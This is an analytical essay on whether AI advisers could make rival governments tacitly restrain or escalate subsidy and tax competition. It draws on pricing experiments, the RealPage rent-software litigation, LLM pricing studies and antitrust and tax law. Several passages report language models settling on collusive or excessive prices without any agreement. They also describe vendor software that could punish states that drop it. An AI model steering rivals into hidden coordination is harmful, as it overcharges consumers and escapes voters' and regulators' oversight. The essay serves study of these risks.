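Two sellers who both took the advice each earned an average of 69 a round, compared with 120 for two who handed over control completely. Governments could have similar trouble if an adviser recommended one round of hard bidding as a punishment and a cautious governor agreed to only half of it. The rival might not recognize the offer as a punishment, and the adviser might recommend another round.

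The advice did produce restraint at first. In the opening round of the first game, the market price was about 3.3 among sellers who could get recommendations, compared with 2.4 among those who couldn't, although it fell sharply in the next round. By the fifth game, the difference in opening prices had almost disappeared. Because governments rarely meet the same rival, the opening recommendation may matter more for them than it did in the laboratory. A single restrained offer could save one state a lot of money even if the restraint didn't last.

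#### Wanting to beat the other side

Some participants accepted lower earnings as long as their opponent lost more. In the group that could hand over control, people who kept setting their own prices often faced a rival run by the program. In about a third of those markets, they undercut the program with a price of 3, matched its price of 1 to end the punishment, and then undercut it again. If they did this perfectly, they averaged 105 a round and their opponent averaged 15. They would have earned 120 by keeping to the top price. The participants had practised against the program and knew its record, so Normann and colleagues attribute the undercutting to a wish to outperform the other player.

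A governor may want to beat a neighbouring state because doing so makes the news. An AI adviser would misjudge such a governor if it assumed that rival states wanted only the best deal for their residents. It might then recommend restraint in bidding for new plants, and its own state might lose one after another.

#### Officials are not laboratory volunteers

Professionals could rely on AI either more or less than these volunteers did. People tend to trust automated advice too much, which is called automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that this bias persists with new AI tools. It appears to vary with the task, the design of the software and whether users are accountable for the result. Early experience with a system also strongly shapes how people use it later, so if an adviser did well on its first few plants, people might check its advice on the next ones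 less carefully.

Training seems to reduce automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US military academy at West Point with similar members of the public and found that the cadets were less prone to it. Experienced negotiators in a development agency might be similarly hard to sway, but a small town that bids for a data centre once in a generation has no such staff and would have the least experience to check the advice against.

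Some kinds of advice need less cooperation from officials than others. An estimate of what a plant is worth can change an offer if one budget office accepts it. Restraint works only if officials in every competing government keep their offers low, bid hard after a breach, and then return to low offers. The laboratory participants often failed to return to low offers, even when the program told them exactly when to do it.

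## What if rival governments consult the same model or vendor?

The reasoning so far has mostly assumed that each government has its own adviser. But only a few companies make the leading language models, so rival governments could easily end up using the same one. Their offers might then move together even if their officials never spoke to each other.

The risk depends on what the governments share. A vendor could pool its clients' private data and use one state's plans when advising another. It could sell rival states the same software but keep their data separate. Or the states could have no vendor in common but ask the same public chatbot similar questions.

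### When a vendor pools its clients' data

The best evidence on pooled data comes from the American rental market. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to the owners and managers of large apartment buildings. According to the Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), two RealPage products drew on confidential data from competing landlords for each recommendation, including rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts.

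Landlords could reject a recommendation, but the design favoured higher rents. The software calculated a floor and a ceiling from competitors' data, and it could recommend a rent above the ceiling but not below the floor. The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage* (2026) adds that, according to the complaint, RealPage made recommendations slow to reject and encouraged landlords to accept them automatically. A landlord who accepts automatically is delegating the decision to the software. In the experiment by Normann and colleagues, prices stayed highest when both sellers chose to delegate.

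The Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six property managers as defendants the following January. It alleged that landlords had unlawfully agreed to share sensitive data through RealPage, and that each had agreed with RealPage to use software they knew would align rents. Most of the alleged coordination therefore went through the vendor, although landlords also discussed pricing at meetings RealPage held for its users.

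Under the settlement, RealPage can no longer use competitors' nonpublic data to calculate recommendations, apart from narrow exceptions. It may still train its models on such data if it is at least 12 months old and doesn't come from active leases. Landlords must set their own limits on how far a recommended rent can move, and the limits must be the same for increases and decreases. A monitor will check compliance for three years, which the department can extend by 18 months. The judgment lasts seven years, but the department can end it after four.

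MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) reported the court's approval on 18 May. RealPage did not have to admit wrongdoing, and North Carolina's own case against it continued, according to WSOC-TV. In a separate class action, a Tennessee court approved settlements of nearly $360 million for renters (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*).

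#### What happened to rents

*Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026) traced which management companies adopted pricing software between 2005 and 2019. In the recession of 2008 to 2010, buildings with the software had lower rents and fewer empty apartments than similar buildings without it. In the recovery, they had higher rents and more empty apartments. So the software partly just helped landlords follow the market.

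Where more neighbouring buildings used the same software, its users charged higher rents and had more empty apartments. If the software had only tracked the market, rents and occupancy would have risen or fallen together.

Higher costs in those neighbourhoods might also explain the pattern, so Calder-Wang and Kim modelled how renters choose apartments. They then tested whether landlords' rents looked more like those of separate competitors or of a group maximizing its combined profit. Before RealPage bought its main rival in 2017, the rents of landlords using the same program looked more like those of a group. Calder-Wang and Kim found no significant coordination between users of different programs.

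The size of the effect is uncertain. The paper puts the extra charge at $25 per apartment per month, but slides that Calder-Wang and Kim presented six days later give $53. Across the 4.2 million apartments involved, those figures come to about $1.3 billion and $2.7 billion a year. White House economists had earlier estimated $70 a month, according to NLIHC's *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis of Costs*. The White House's *The cost of anticompetitive pricing algorithms in rental housing* (2024) says its analysis covers only the harm from coordination, not any benefit from better pricing.

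Calder-Wang and Kim had no access to the software and say their results are "not forensic evidence of collusion". Pooled information can also change prices when everyone is still competing. In a preliminary draft, *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) try to separate that effect from collusion.

#### The same arrangement for subsidies

A vendor or consultant that prepared offers for several states could collect much the same information:

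| Rents | Subsidies |
|---|---|
| Rents in signed leases | Signed packages, including parts that the public never sees |
| Renewal offers | Offers to a firm that has not yet chosen |
| Occupancy forecasts | How badly officials want the plant, and how much they have budgeted |
| A floor on recommended rents | A cap on the recommended cost per job |

RealPage had fresh data on a very large number of leases. Large incentive packages are rare, so a vendor advising governments would learn much less from statistics on them. One rival government's current offer would be far more useful to the vendor.

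But knowing a rival's plans does not always make a state bid less. Suppose two states each make one sealed offer for a plant, and each knows only that the plant's value to the other is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Auction theory predicts that each will offer half of its own valuation, so a state that values the plant at 100 offers 50. If a shared consultant told each state the other's valuation, the state with the higher valuation would offer just enough to exceed the other's. The state that values the plant at 100 would then offer about 60 if its rival valued it at 60, and about 20 if its rival valued it at 20. Averaged over all possible valuations, the winning offer is about 33 with or without the consultant.

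Pooling becomes dangerous when the vendor uses the data to hold offers down. The vendor could see a client's secret offer as soon as it was made, so a state that broke a truce would face a quick response. The vendor could also choose in advance which state should win each plant and advise the others to make weak offers. This role would be much like that of the trusted mediator that helped language models in the tests by Cobben and colleagues.

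Consultants could do all this without shared software. A close parallel in the rent case is Willow Bridge, a company that manages over 240,000 apartments for many owners. The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) describes a proposed settlement that would stop the company from combining those owners' pricing data, even though all of them are its clients. An equivalent rule would bar a subsidy consultant from using one state's confidential offer to advise another. Whether antitrust law could impose such a rule on governments' advisers is a separate question.

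### When a vendor keeps its clients' data apart

Rivals can also coordinate through a shared rule. The American Antitrust Institute gives an example in which rents rise even though nobody shares any data. RealPage recommends an arbitrary 20 per cent increase to every landlord in a market. Each landlord knows its competitors have probably received similar advice, so it can safely raise its rents by 10 per cent.

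A vendor has to persuade clients to pay for its advice, which limits how much restraint it can recommend. The economist Joseph Harrington analysed this problem in a 2022 paper on outsourced pricing software. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) draws on that paper in discussing vendors that serve competing firms. In Harrington's model, the software lets a seller adjust its price to changes in demand. If its rival subscribes, a seller will pay no more for the software than the extra profit it would earn by subscribing too.

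A small example shows the result. Two sellers have no costs, and each sells this many units a day:

units sold = a − 2 × own price + rival's price

Half of all days are quiet (a = 18) and half are busy (a = 30). A seller without the software can't tell which is which, so it charges the same price every day.

| How the vendor designs the software | Price on quiet and busy days | Average profit with the software | Average profit without it | Most a seller would pay |
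|---|---|---|---|---|
| To compete | 6 and 10 | 136 | 128 | 8 |
| To maximize the sellers' combined profit | 9 and 15 | 153 | 162 | nothing |
| To earn the highest fee | 5 and 11 | 137 | 128 | 9 |

The cartel-like design would earn the sellers the most, but neither would buy it, because a seller without it could undercut the high prices of a rival that used it. The vendor earns the most from a design that keeps the average price at the competitive level of 8 but makes prices vary more. Customers still lose overall because they pay more on the days they buy most.

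Subsidy advice has the same problem. If one state's adviser tells it to stop at 10 for the plant worth 100, the other state does better in that contest by cancelling its subscription and offering 11. On Harrington's reasoning, a vendor would keep the average offer the same but vary offers more, making them smaller for firms that already favour the region and larger for firms that could go anywhere.

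The calculation changes if the vendor programs the software to offer 10 when all the rivals subscribe and to bid up to 100 against any state that doesn't. A state that cancelled would then gain almost nothing from later plants, so a patient state would keep paying. Antitrust investigators would want to know whether a vendor's advice depended on who else was a client.

Experiments only partly support the Institute's worry about shared rules. The common recommendations that Hunold and Werner tested did not raise average prices, but the hidden bias in the advice that Rebholz and colleagues gave produced lasting restraint. If a vendor gave every state the same biased estimate of what plants are worth, it could have a similar effect, and officials would still think they were competing.

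### When rivals use the same public model

Two copies of a language model have the same learned parameters, so they give each possible answer the same probability when they receive the same question. The software usually picks an answer with some randomness, but if one answer is much more likely than the rest, both copies will nearly always produce it, even without any contact between them.

Jun Yeong Lee's *Who Leads and Who Collects*, from October 2026, shows that sellers using the same model can choose identical prices. Lee had models from four companies set prices in a simulated market and recorded the first price of 220 sellers for each model. Every seller run by Google's Gemini opened at 3.00, and every seller run by Anthropic's Claude opened at 2.50, even though randomness was switched on. Opening prices varied a good deal among sellers run by DeepSeek, which averaged 2.74, and among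 those run by OpenAI's GPT, which averaged 1.87.

The sellers in Lee's study all received nearly identical instructions. Officials in two states would word their questions differently and attach different files, so the answers they received would probably match less closely.

Different models can also agree, as four companies' chatbots did on the 2025 tariff formula, and they often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Random guessing among three wrong answers would produce agreement a third of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

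#### The same advice can be to outbid

A shared model can start a race to the bottom by giving rival governments the same sensible-looking advice. Take the two countries that each tax 1,000 of capital at 20 per cent, where each one's best reply to the other is to charge 15. Suppose both finance ministries consult the same model in the same week, and both follow its advice to charge 15. No capital moves, and each country collects 150 instead of 200.

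If copies of the same model advised both governments, they might recommend that neither cut. But they would need information about who else was using the model, and a country could still gain by ignoring the advice.

Shared errors also affect the bidding. Suppose a plant is worth 100 to every state, and an adviser is equally likely to value it at 85 or 115. With separate advisers that make independent errors, the winning offer in an open auction averages 92.5 when two states compete and about 109 when five do. If all the states rely on one model, they all get the same figure, so the winner pays 85 or 115, and the average is 100 however many states compete. A shared model would therefore raise the average winning offer when two states compete but lower it when five do. When the model's estimate was too high, every state would overbid at the same time.

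Copies of the same model can even settle on a figure that is bad for everyone using them. In four of the 20 markets where Gemini ran every seller, the price stayed at the opening 3.00, far above the 2.05 that would have maximized combined profit. Each seller in those four markets earned less than half of what it would have made under ordinary competition. The equivalent for governments would be several states making the same tiny offer while the firm built its plant abroad.

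### Markets with different models

Lee's main experiment tested rivals that used different models. It used the kind of market that Calvano and colleagues built, but with four sellers and a competitive price of 1.33. Lee chose each company's cheapest model and set its reasoning to the minimum. Lee showed the models the last 20 rounds of prices and told them to maximize long-run profit. Each combination of models ran 20 times for 200 rounds, and the table covers the last 50 rounds of each run.

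| Models running the four sellers | Profit gain | Average price | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Gemini | 72% | 2.29 | 19 |
| Four Claude | 79% | 1.91 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −15% | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% | 1.82 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | 1.56 | 16 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 35% | 2.06 | 1 |
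| Two Claude, two GPT | −4% | 1.55 | 3 |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | −11% | 1.55 | 2 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 | 5 |

The all-GPT markets had low profits, usually because GPT's prices drifted so high that customers stopped buying. An investigator who looked only at profits would mistake this for competition.

Gemini was the price leader. It set the highest opening price and cut it often in the first 30 rounds, but it tended to stop cutting while the price was still high. When Gemini shared a market with Claude or DeepSeek, the other model usually settled at or just below Gemini's price. GPT kept adjusting its price, so the market rarely settled when GPT ran two of the four sellers.

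In the markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini, the leader, charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79, but DeepSeek's profit gain was 87 per cent, against 59 per cent for Gemini. Across all the two-model markets, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. The exception was the market with one of each, where Claude earned slightly more than DeepSeek.

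After round 30, Gemini cut its price in only 22 per cent of the cases where a rival had just undercut it, and Claude did so in 18 per cent. The high prices lasted with little retaliation, so they may have come more from inertia than from the kind of tacit coordination that depends on threats.

Gemini still kept many of its customers, but a state whose adviser led in restraint could lose the whole plant to a state whose adviser was slightly less restrained. The losing state's governor would soon stop listening to the adviser. Tax competition is closer to Lee's market, because a country with a slightly higher rate keeps most of its capital.

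### Do different vendors protect competition?

The best protection against pooled data would be to require rival states to use different vendors, since no single vendor would then hold both sides' plans. The rent study supports this because it found signs of coordination among users of the same program but not between users of different programs.

It would do less about shared models. Two vendors may build their products on the same language model, so states that hire different vendors could still have the same adviser. Even different models offer uncertain protection. The average profit gain in Lee's experiment was 31 per cent in mixed markets and 40 per cent in markets with a single model, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Lee also cites an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which pairs of models from different companies colluded about as much as pairs of the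 same model. Keppo and colleagues found that a difference in size between models also had little effect.

The effect of mixing models depends on which ones are combined. Replacing two of four Claude sellers with Gemini raised the profit gain from 79 to 92 per cent, while replacing them with DeepSeek lowered it to 33 per cent. The drop was clearest when all four sellers used different models. These comparisons rest on 20 runs each, and most of the individual effects are too uncertain to rely on after correcting for the number of combinations tested.

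The effect also depends on how many rivals depart from the common approach. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) tested mixtures of older learning programs, including a variant of UCB that tends to keep prices high. When one seller used a different program, prices fell but stayed above the competitive level. With ten sellers, prices were above that level only if most sellers used the UCB variant. Collusion is more fragile when governments compete for a plant, because one aggressive adviser is enough to end it.

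A rule about vendors could also backfire. Mixing models might replace restraint with instability instead of steady competition, as GPT did in Lee's markets, and instability would make it harder for governments to plan their budgets. A regulator's list of safe combinations would also soon be out of date. Lee expects the ranking of models to change as companies release new ones, and an update to a widely used model would change the advice on the same day for every state that relied on it.

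## Would coordination between governments be harmful, and is it lawful?

AI advice that led governments to bid less or keep taxes higher would not necessarily harm the public. It would move money from firms to the treasury, and how much residents benefited would depend on how officials used that money. Economists have debated for decades whether this kind of restraint is harmful, and they disagree mainly about what governments want.

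### If governments serve their residents

In the standard model, tax competition leaves every jurisdiction with fewer public services than its residents would pay for. Wilson's survey, *Theories of Tax Competition*, attributes this to governments ignoring the revenue that other states gain when a business leaves to avoid a tax rise. Suppose a state raises its tax and a business with taxable profits of 100 moves to a state with a tax rate of 20 per cent. The second state collects an extra 20, but the first considers only its own loss, so it keeps its tax too low, as does every other state. Economists call this effect on other states' revenue a fiscal externality.

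On this view, AI advisers that led governments to compete less on tax would benefit residents, because they would bring about a joint tax rise that the governments had failed to negotiate. Catenaro and Vidal come close to saying this about tacit coordination in general, suggesting that it could make a central tax authority "largely unnecessary".

The argument that competition for capital does harm depends on which taxes governments can use. Zodrow and Mieszkowski show that if local governments could charge every resident a flat sum, they would not tax capital at all and would still provide the right level of services. Competition does harm in their model because governments have to rely on taxing capital. A state that raises most of its money from sales or income taxes would therefore have less to gain from restraint in competing over capital taxes.

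Tiebout (1956), in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*, took a more favorable view of competition, starting from the assumption that people can move. In the model, households know what each community charges and provides, and they move to the one that suits them best. A family with children might choose good schools, while someone else chooses a municipal golf course. Their moves reveal how much they value public services, which they have reason to understate if a tax collector asks.

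Later economists extended the idea to firms. Suppose a plant costs a town 30 a year in roads, fire protection and other services. Competing towns would cut the plant's tax to 30 and stop, since they would lose money at any lower rate. If they held back from competing and charged 50, the plant would pay 20 more than its services cost. Tiebout's followers would call the extra 20 an overcharge, but in Zodrow and Mieszkowski's model it might pay for the schools.

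Tiebout assumed many communities and people who live on dividends, so that nobody has to move for a job. Those assumptions fit suburbs around a big city better than states competing for a car factory. But households in his model do better when communities differ, so an AI adviser that recommended the same taxes and services to every town would also harm them by reducing their choice, even if the average tax was about right.

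### If governments serve themselves

Brennan and Buchanan, in *The Power to Tax*, imagine a government that wants as much money as it can get for its own purposes. They call it Leviathan. If it must spend a share *a* of its revenue *R* on public services, it keeps the rest:

surplus = (1 − a) × R

If *a* is 0.7, a truce that raised revenue from 100 to 140 would cost taxpayers 40 and give them services costing only 28. The government would keep the other 12. Competition limits this because people and capital can leave.

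Brennan and Buchanan therefore treat tax coordination as a cartel. They would bar jurisdictions from agreeing on uniform rates, and they prefer many small governments, partly because collusion is harder to organize in a larger group. They also expect governments to ask a higher authority to run the cartel. A central government could collect the taxes, share out the money and give less to any state that undercut the others.

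Brennan and Buchanan concede that competition is an imperfect check. A place with sunny beaches or oil can overtax people who want to stay there. In one of their models, competition even eliminates a public good that everyone wants. If the good benefits the whole country and moving costs nothing, any local government that taxes its residents to pay for it loses them all, so none provides it. They acknowledge this loss but say that waste by a central government could be larger.

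Their reasoning is a weaker objection to restraint in subsidy bidding than to restraint in tax competition. They point out that citizens gain from taxes that fall on outsiders, however wasteful their own government is, because they get some services at no cost to themselves. A firm whose shareholders live elsewhere is an outsider in this sense. If two states offer 10 for a plant instead of 100, residents get some benefit from the 90 saved unless officials waste all of it. The cartel objection is strong again if the shareholders live in the competing states, or if the question is what is best for the whole country.

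### Edwards and Keen's condition

In 1996, Jeremy Edwards and Michael Keen combined the two views in one model. Its politicians care about both residents' welfare and money they can divert to themselves. Competition is then better for residents than coordination if the elasticity of the tax base is lower than politicians' marginal propensity to waste public money, according to *The effects of tax competition when politicians create rents* (Eggert and Sørensen, 2007). The elasticity measures how much of its tax base a government loses when it alone raises its tax. The marginal propensity to waste is the share of an extra dollar of revenue that politicians would divert.

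The earlier example from the standard model shows why these two numbers matter. The elasticity there was 0.2, and the government stopped raising its tax when the last dollar of services was worth $1.25 to residents. If all governments now raise the tax together, no capital leaves, and an extra dollar of revenue costs residents just one dollar. What they get back depends on how much officials divert:

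| Officials divert, from the extra dollar | Value to residents of the services it buys | Gain or loss to residents |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $1.25 | +25 cents |
| 10 cents | $1.125 | +12.5 cents |
| 20 cents | $1.00 | 0 |
| 30 cents | $0.875 | −12.5 cents |

Residents break even when the share diverted equals the elasticity. If the elasticity is ε and the diverted share is w, the services are worth (1 − w) / (1 − ε) dollars, which is more than one dollar when ε is greater than w. The more easily capital moves, the more waste residents can tolerate and still gain from coordination.

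The condition concerns the next dollar, so a government that wasted money in the past might still meet it if it would spend new revenue on schools. It also covers only a small joint increase. As services improve, each additional dollar spent on them is worth less, so a large increase could hurt residents even if officials were perfectly honest. Software might not stop at the right point. In the pricing experiments, two patient copies of GPT-5-mini raised their prices well past the level that would have earned them the most.

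Putting real numbers into the condition is hard. *Interstate Tax Competition, Incentives to Collude, and Federal Influences* (Benson, 1990) reports an estimate that a 10 per cent rise in a state's taxes relative to other states' eventually cuts its relative capital investment by about 10 per cent. An elasticity that high would favour coordination almost regardless of waste. But the estimate dates from 1986 and describes investment, which is only part of what states tax.

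Brülhart and Jametti (2019), in *Does tax competition tame the Leviathan?*, compare Swiss municipalities between 1990 and 2009 rather than measuring either quantity directly. They point out that both sides expect competition to lower taxes, so lower taxes cannot show who is right. A small municipality ignores most of the effects of its tax on everyone else. Ignoring the capital it takes from its neighbours pushes its tax too low, while ignoring how its tax shrinks the tax base of the canton above it pushes its tax too high.

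Smaller municipalities set higher tax rates where citizens voted directly on local taxes, but not where elected officials had more freedom. Brülhart and Jametti conclude that competition was restraining officials who would otherwise have taxed too much. Those officials still faced possible referendums, so the effect might be stronger in other countries. The study supports Brennan and Buchanan's suspicion, but it cannot show what share of an extra dollar officials would have diverted.

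Eggert and Sørensen object to treating the diverted money as pure waste. In their model, politicians buy votes by overpaying public employees, who are citizens too. A little tax competition helps by limiting the overpayment, but too much leaves public services short of money. They call competition "a badly targeted remedy against political distortions". Once it has eliminated all the overpayment, raising capital taxes jointly always makes society better off.

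In the model in *Welfare effects of tax competition*, impatient politicians take more for themselves while in office, so their citizens have the most to gain from competition between governments. In repeated-game theory, impatient governments are also the least able to sustain tacit restraint from competing. Such restraint would therefore tend to appear where politicians are patient and the public has less need of competition to control them. AI could change this if faster detection of rivals' moves allowed impatient governments to sustain restraint too.

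### Does bidding put plants in the right place?

Even a government that wastes nothing might do harm by limiting its bids, if bidding sends firms to the places that value them most. In the earlier example of two dissimilar states, bidding sent the plant to State 2 and raised the combined value by 1. If both states had stopped bidding at 2, the firm would have chosen State 1 and that gain would have been lost.

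The states could limit their offers without sending the plant to the wrong place. If State 1 offered nothing, State 2 could win the plant for slightly more than 3 and keep a gain of nearly 4. But the states would have to know which of them valued the plant more, and State 1 would have to give up a plant it wanted. An equal limit on both offers is easier to arrive at, but it sends the plant to the wrong place.

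The 4.3 per cent benefit that Slattery measured is small, and it disappears if states slightly overvalue the plants. Mitchell, Farren and colleagues argue in *The Economics of a Targeted Economic Development Subsidy* (2019) that overvaluation is common, partly because the usual forecasts leave out what residents would otherwise have done with the money.

Their main example is the electronics maker Foxconn. In 2017, Wisconsin agreed to pay it about $3.6 billion for a factory that was expected to employ up to 13,000 people, or around $274,000 per job. Foxconn soon planned a smaller factory instead. Mitchell and colleagues estimated that this version would have received about $1.2 billion for 3,250 jobs, or about $360,000 per job. A state audit found that firms with Wisconsin subsidies created, on average, about 34 per cent of the jobs they had promised.

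Mitchell and colleagues want governments to attract business with low taxes and sensible rules that apply to everyone, and they object to favours for chosen firms. Someone who shares their view could welcome restraint in subsidy bidding but oppose it in competition over general tax rates. The case for restraint is stronger for subsidies, where competition usually directly benefits one large company and the gain from firms choosing better locations is slight.

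### Restraint that nobody chose

Governments have often tried to coordinate in public. In the 1980s, the governors of Minnesota and Wisconsin pledged that their states would not recruit each other's businesses, though each could still deal with firms that approached it first. Benson reports that Indiana and Illinois refused to join. Because the pledge was public, voters could judge it and hold their governor to it.

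Tacit coordination between people is harder to judge. When Montana raised its tax on surface-mined coal to 30 per cent, Wyoming, its main rival, raised its own tax by much less. Benson describes a study that found the two states could have charged much more if they had colluded, though they still captured sizable profits from the coal. Voters could see both tax rates and ask their legislators to defend them, but they could not tell whether Wyoming was refraining from undercutting Montana or just wanted more revenue.

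With AI advisers, the officials might not know either. A model could recommend a low offer because it predicted that a rival would retaliate, because it was trained to be cautious, or because its vendor had other clients to protect. The official would see the figure and a plausible explanation, and the legislature would see only the figure. If the state stopped competing in this way, no one would have decided that it should, so voters would have no decision to reverse.

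One reply is that residents should care about results. If a truce improves their schools, it may not matter whether two governors negotiated it or it arose unintentionally from two programs' advice. Economists don't normally object when a market produces a good outcome that nobody planned.

But results depend on who controls the money, and coordination that bypasses voters removes one of the controls. The Swiss evidence suggests that competition does the most good where citizens have less direct say over taxes. Restraint that officials don't understand and citizens can't see would weaken both competition and voter control. An open agreement can also include exceptions that software wouldn't be expected to produce, such as permission for a poor county to offer more. Governments can also refuse to sign an agreement. The European Union generally needs every member's consent to harmonize taxes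 on income and profits, so tacit coordination through software could produce a result that one of those governments had vetoed.

The same objection applies to a race to the bottom. If advisers that calculate better replies drew states into a subsidy war, no legislature would have chosen the war either.

A government could remove much of the problem by choosing its adviser's goal in public. A legislature might instruct the adviser to recommend matching a rival's cuts but never cutting first, or to ignore effects on other states. Voters could then judge the rule even if they never saw the individual recommendations.

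### US antitrust law

The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. In *Parker v. Brown* (1943), the Supreme Court held that Congress had not meant it to apply to a state's own acts. California was running a programme that kept up the price of raisins, nearly all of which went to buyers outside the state. The same programme would have been illegal if growers had arranged it by themselves. A state legislature that held down its subsidies would probably have the same immunity as California.

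AI-driven restraint would escape the Act even if states had no immunity. Firms that match each other's prices don't break the Act unless they have agreed to do so, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007). If two states' advisers recommended low offers only because each expected the other to retaliate, there would be no agreement to prosecute.

Other bodies that bid for firms have less protection. A city is immune only if it is carrying out a clear state policy to replace competition, though a 1984 law protects cities from having to pay damages. Many places bid through private non-profit development corporations, which to be immune must show that they are following a clear state policy and that the state actively supervises them. In 2015 the Supreme Court refused immunity to North Carolina's dental board, a state agency run mostly by practising dentists, because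 the state had not supervised it.

The body most at risk would be an unsupervised private development corporation that knowingly joined its rivals in following a shared adviser. The RealPage case suggests that the vendor would be at risk too. But before holding either liable, a court would have to decide whether offering a tax break is commerce or an act of government that the Sherman Act doesn't cover.

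### Agreements between US states

The Constitution's Compact Clause requires states to get Congress's consent before entering into "any Agreement or Compact" with each other. But since *Virginia v. Tennessee* (1893), the Supreme Court has required consent only for agreements that could increase the states' power at the expense of the federal government. In 1978, the Court upheld a compact on taxing multistate businesses even though Congress had never approved the compact, partly because each member could still set its own tax rates and leave at any time.

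*Northeast Bancorp v. Board of Governors* (1985) involved something closer to tacit coordination. Connecticut and Massachusetts had passed similar laws to let in banks from within New England and keep out others. The Court doubted that this was a compact because the states had created no joint body, neither law depended on the other state's action, and each state could repeal its law alone. The same would be true of restraint that emerged from separate AI advisers, so the Compact Clause would almost certainly not apply to it. A public agreement to follow one adviser's recommendations would be more likely to count as a compact, especially if neither state could withdraw.

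Legislators in more than a dozen states have introduced a compact to limit subsidies. The basic version would stop members from offering a company its own tax break or grant to move a facility from another member state. Members could still bid for new plants, which get the largest packages. An AI adviser would be recommending a breach of the compact if it told a member state to use such a subsidy to lure a factory from another member, but not if it recommended a low offer, whatever its reason.

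Federal law does little to stop a race to the bottom. Benson notes that Congress and the courts rarely interfere with states' powers to tax. When Ohio taxpayers challenged the tax credits that helped keep a Jeep factory in Toledo, the Supreme Court ruled in *DaimlerChrysler v. Cuno* (2006) that they had no right to sue in federal court.

### State aid in the European Union

The European Union restricts subsidy bidding directly. Its treaty bans government aid that favours particular firms and distorts trade between member states, unless an exception applies. Governments must usually get the European Commission's approval before they pay, though smaller and standard kinds of aid are exempt. A company that receives unlawful aid must repay it with interest. In 2024 the EU's highest court upheld an order for Ireland to recover up to €13 billion from Apple because Irish tax rulings had favoured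 the company.

These rules apply to a subsidy however the government calculated it. If an AI adviser urged one member state to outbid another, the limits on regional aid would still apply, so the rules would block part of a race to the bottom. They would not prevent restraint, because a government doesn't need permission to offer less. They also don't set a minimum tax rate. Ireland could lawfully charge every company 12.5 per cent, but it broke the rules by giving Apple special treatment.

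The Commission relaxed the limits in 2023 to let members match subsidies from outside Europe for some green industries. The aid could not exceed the lower of the foreign offer and the amount needed to make the European site viable. This cap gives a government a reason to check whether the foreign offer is real, and checking would also protect it from an adviser that believed everything a firm said about rival bids.

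EU competition law, like the Sherman Act, would be hard to apply to the governments themselves. The EU ban on cartels covers businesses, and a ministry that sets taxes isn't acting as one. A vendor that coordinated its clients' offers is a business, but the Commission would still have to show that the arrangement restricted competition in a market.

### The global minimum tax after 2026

The global minimum tax is the largest open attempt to limit tax competition. It aims to make multinational groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million pay at least 15 per cent on their profits in every country where they operate. A country that charges less can collect the difference itself through a domestic top-up tax. If it doesn't, the parent company's home country can collect it under the Income Inclusion Rule, or other countries can under the Undertaxed Profits Rule, so the low rate brings the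 company no benefit.

On 5 January 2026, the countries in the agreement exempted groups with a US parent from both of those rules, for fiscal years starting on or after 1 January. They did so in recognition of America's own minimum tax rules, according to EY's *OECD releases 'side-by-side' arrangement exempting US multinationals* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Countries Carve Out US Business From Global Minimum Tax* reports that more than 145 countries are participating. Some needed new legislation, which could take up to a year, according to Bloomberg Tax's *OECD Says ‘Side-by-Side’ Deal Will be Applied Jan. 1 by Nations* (2026).

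Domestic top-up taxes still apply to American companies, as Chambers' *International Tax 2026* (2026) points out. The effect of the exemption therefore depends on whether the host country has one. Suppose a US company's subsidiary earns 100 in a country that taxes it at 5 per cent, leaving aside the American tax and some smaller allowances:

| Does the host have a top-up tax? | Original rules | With the US exemption |
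|---|---|---|
| Yes | The host collects 15 | The host collects 15 |
| No | The host collects 5 and other countries collect 10 | The host collects 5 and the company keeps 10 |

A country without a top-up tax once had little to gain from a low rate, because other governments would take what the company saved. It can now use a low rate to compete for American companies again, so an AI adviser working out its country's best response to other governments' policies might even recommend repealing the top-up tax. America's own minimum tax limits the advantage, but it pools a company's foreign profits, so high taxes in one country can offset low taxes in another.

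The January package also protects some tax incentives from the top-up. Weil's *OECD Inclusive Framework Reaches Agreement on Pillar Two Side-by-Side Package* lists a safe harbour for incentives based on "substance", meaning real activity such as employing people and using equipment. Governments may respond by competing less through low rates and more through credits for plants and jobs. In *The OECD’s “Side-by-Side” System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax*, a brief for a group that campaigns against tax havens, Milin and Georges call the resulting system fragmented and flawed but prefer it to abandoning the minimum tax.

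The minimum tax allows governments to keep their rates above 15 per cent, with or without AI advice. The exemption for American companies could even make those higher rates easier to sustain. In Kiss's model, a minimum tax weakened tacit coordination by making the punishment for undercutting milder. If countries can again tax American companies below 15 per cent, they can threaten harsher punishment, which might keep their rates up, though this is only a theoretical possibility.

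## What could detect coordination or a race driven by AI advice?

When rival governments make similar offers, investigators can seldom tell why from the offers alone. The states may face the same costs, copy each other's packages, answer to similar voters or hold back because each fears retaliation. Large deals are also rare. The 543 packages that Slattery and Zidar examined come to about 11 per state over 16 years, so a test designed for daily petrol prices would have very little data. Investigators would also need evidence from the adviser and government files.

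### Screening the offers

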